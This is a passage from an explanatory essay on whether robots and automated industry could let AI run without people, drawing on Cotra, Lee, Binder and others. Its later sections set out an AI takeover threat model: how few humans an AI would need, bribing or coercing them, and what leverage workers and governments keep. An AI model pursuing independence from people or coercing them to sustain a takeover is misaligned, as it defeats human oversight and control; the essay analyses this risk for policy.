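The number of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but from a tiny base. They can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. Robotic arms do much more, mainly in car and electronics factories, but people usually have to bring them the parts.

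Researchers disagree about whether robots are limited mainly by their bodies or by their control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of "an extremely drunk person", but it also describes a surgical robot that, when controlled by a person, can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving notes that people have used remote-controlled manipulators on radioactive material since the late 1940s. Robots with cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. If control is the main limit, progress in AI could make existing robots much more useful within a few years.

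Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem too. A human hand is full of touch sensors, heals when cut, and can pick up an egg or a hammer. He is more concerned about reliability. Six years ago he wrote that Starship's small wheeled robots, which deliver lunches along pavements, seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no great breakthrough. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere, possibly because they need too much maintenance for the money they bring in.

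Reliability matters even more for a robot workforce with no people to repair it. A simple formula shows why:

share of robots' work spent on repairs = robot-days per repair ÷ working days between breakdowns

Suppose each repair takes two days of robot work, including making the parts. If robots break down every 100 working days, they spend 2% of their time on repairs. If they break down every seven days, they spend 29%. If a repair takes more work than a robot can do between breakdowns, the robots break down faster than they can repair each other, and eventually none are left. People could still run a factory with such robots by doing repairs themselves, but an AI system that relied on them could not keep running without people.

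### How fast could robots multiply?

A million general-purpose robots would become about a billion after ten doublings. That would take ten years if their number doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months. A billion robots working day and night could do roughly as much physical work as all of the world's workers, who number about three and a half billion.

Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold in a year. In the wartime examples that Denain and Rivière collected, American synthetic rubber production grew fastest, at 4.65-fold a year during the Second World War, and American fighter plane production grew 2.8-fold a year. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The number of robots could double every three months only if they, or an AI directing them, built factories much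 faster than anyone does now.

Even at the current growth rate, humanoid production would run into a shortage of parts in about two and a half years. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a joint's slow, strong movement. The world's entire supply of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect this limit to rise because reducers are much easier to make than chips.

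They also estimated what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand soared. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If production then doubled every year from 10 million, the total number built, including any that had worn out, would pass a billion in early 2037. These figures assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they exclude most of the ways robots could speed it up.

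Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did everything. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aircraft factory needs a certain amount of aluminium, for example, and the smelter needs a certain amount of electricity. If robots and chips replace the workers, they become products like any other, and Binder can use the tables to calculate how quickly the whole system could build a copy of itself. His answer is about a year, or well under two years allowing for construction delays.

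This is far faster than any economy has ever grown. Today's economies grow more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them. An economy that could also build its workers could put nearly all its output into growth. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months even if it gave half of its output to people. The incentive to build such workers would be strong, since a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

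The expansion would start more slowly, because the first robots would need machine tools that are already scarce. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. 404 Media reports that new energy infrastructure can take a decade to build, compared with a year for a data centre, so the four-year figure assumes much faster construction. Binder told the research group Forethought that growth would still be very fast under heavy regulation, partly because any country that held back would fall behind its competitors.

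The calculation is useful, but it depends on AI being able to do every job in those 402 industries. An input-output table records what a chip factory buys but omits what its engineers know. Binder replies that a few tasks that AI could not do would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people to do them.

That is a good argument about growth, but it also implies that very rapid industrial growth is compatible with complete dependence on people. An economy that had grown 20-fold in this way would employ everyone on the tasks that machines couldn't do, and it would stop if those people stopped working. Lee expects something like this, with cheap specialised robots doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest.

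An AI would not need a billion robots just to keep itself running. Suppose Cotra's "tens of millions" means 30 million people, each working 40 hours a week. Robots as capable as people could work all 168 hours, so about 7 million of them could replace everyone. Factories making 10 million a year could supply that many in under nine months. The robots would also have to be in the right places, as Lee points out, because someone has to be at the mine in Chile when the machinery jams. But on this estimate, making robots that capable seems a bigger obstacle than making enough of them.

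An AI system may also be able to keep running without people or ordinary robots. Yudkowsky and Soares list artificial ribosomes, synthetic versions of the structures that build proteins in cells, among the speculative technologies in their story. They argue in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* that nobody can predict which technologies a superintelligence would use, only that those technologies would come close to the limits of physics. Bacteria show that tiny self-copying factories are possible, but not how quickly anyone could design one to maintain computers, and there is no production trend to extrapolate.

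### The years in between

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population was more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will surpass the best human researchers in 2027, the period in which AI is extremely capable but still needs people could last anywhere from a few years to half a century.

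Cotra expects the gap to be short because the companies that build AI and its chips are keen to automate themselves and face little regulation. She doubts practical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. Lee's experience with delivery robots and driverless cars is a good reason to expect longer delays, although human engineers had to solve those problems with little help from AI. He and Cotra largely agree on what evidence would settle the question. Both would watch the number of humanoid robots and how good their hands are, and Lee would pay particular attention to the robots' cost and how easily they can be repaired.

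Cotra and Lee also discussed how many people an AI would still need during those years, which affects how much leverage people have. If it needs 30 million, it cannot easily bribe or threaten them all. Truth Terminal's $50 million would come to less than $2 each for that many people, but $50,000 each for 1,000. Cotra therefore thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people who are coerced or willingly change sides could be enough to sustain an AI takeover.

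Even large numbers of workers have leverage only if they know something is wrong and can act together. Their strongest threat is to stop supplying electricity, which would work within days, but on a shared grid it would also black out homes and hospitals. Refusing to make new chips would do much less immediate harm to everyone else. It would stop the AI from expanding, but the chips already in use could run for years. Refusing is therefore most useful early, while the AI still has too few chips to achieve its goals.

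Governments could try to preserve some leverage by reserving essential jobs for people, such as running power stations or repairing chip-making machines. This would cost little at first, because people do those jobs now. The policy would become harder to sustain if rivals automated fully. If automated economies doubled every year, a country that automated two years before an equal rival would have four times the rival's output, and much of that output could be weapons.

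People might not notice when they lost this leverage. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research and robots do most of the physical work, while people still do odd jobs. Nobody would be sure whether the machines could keep running without people, and the only conclusive test would be for everyone to stop working.
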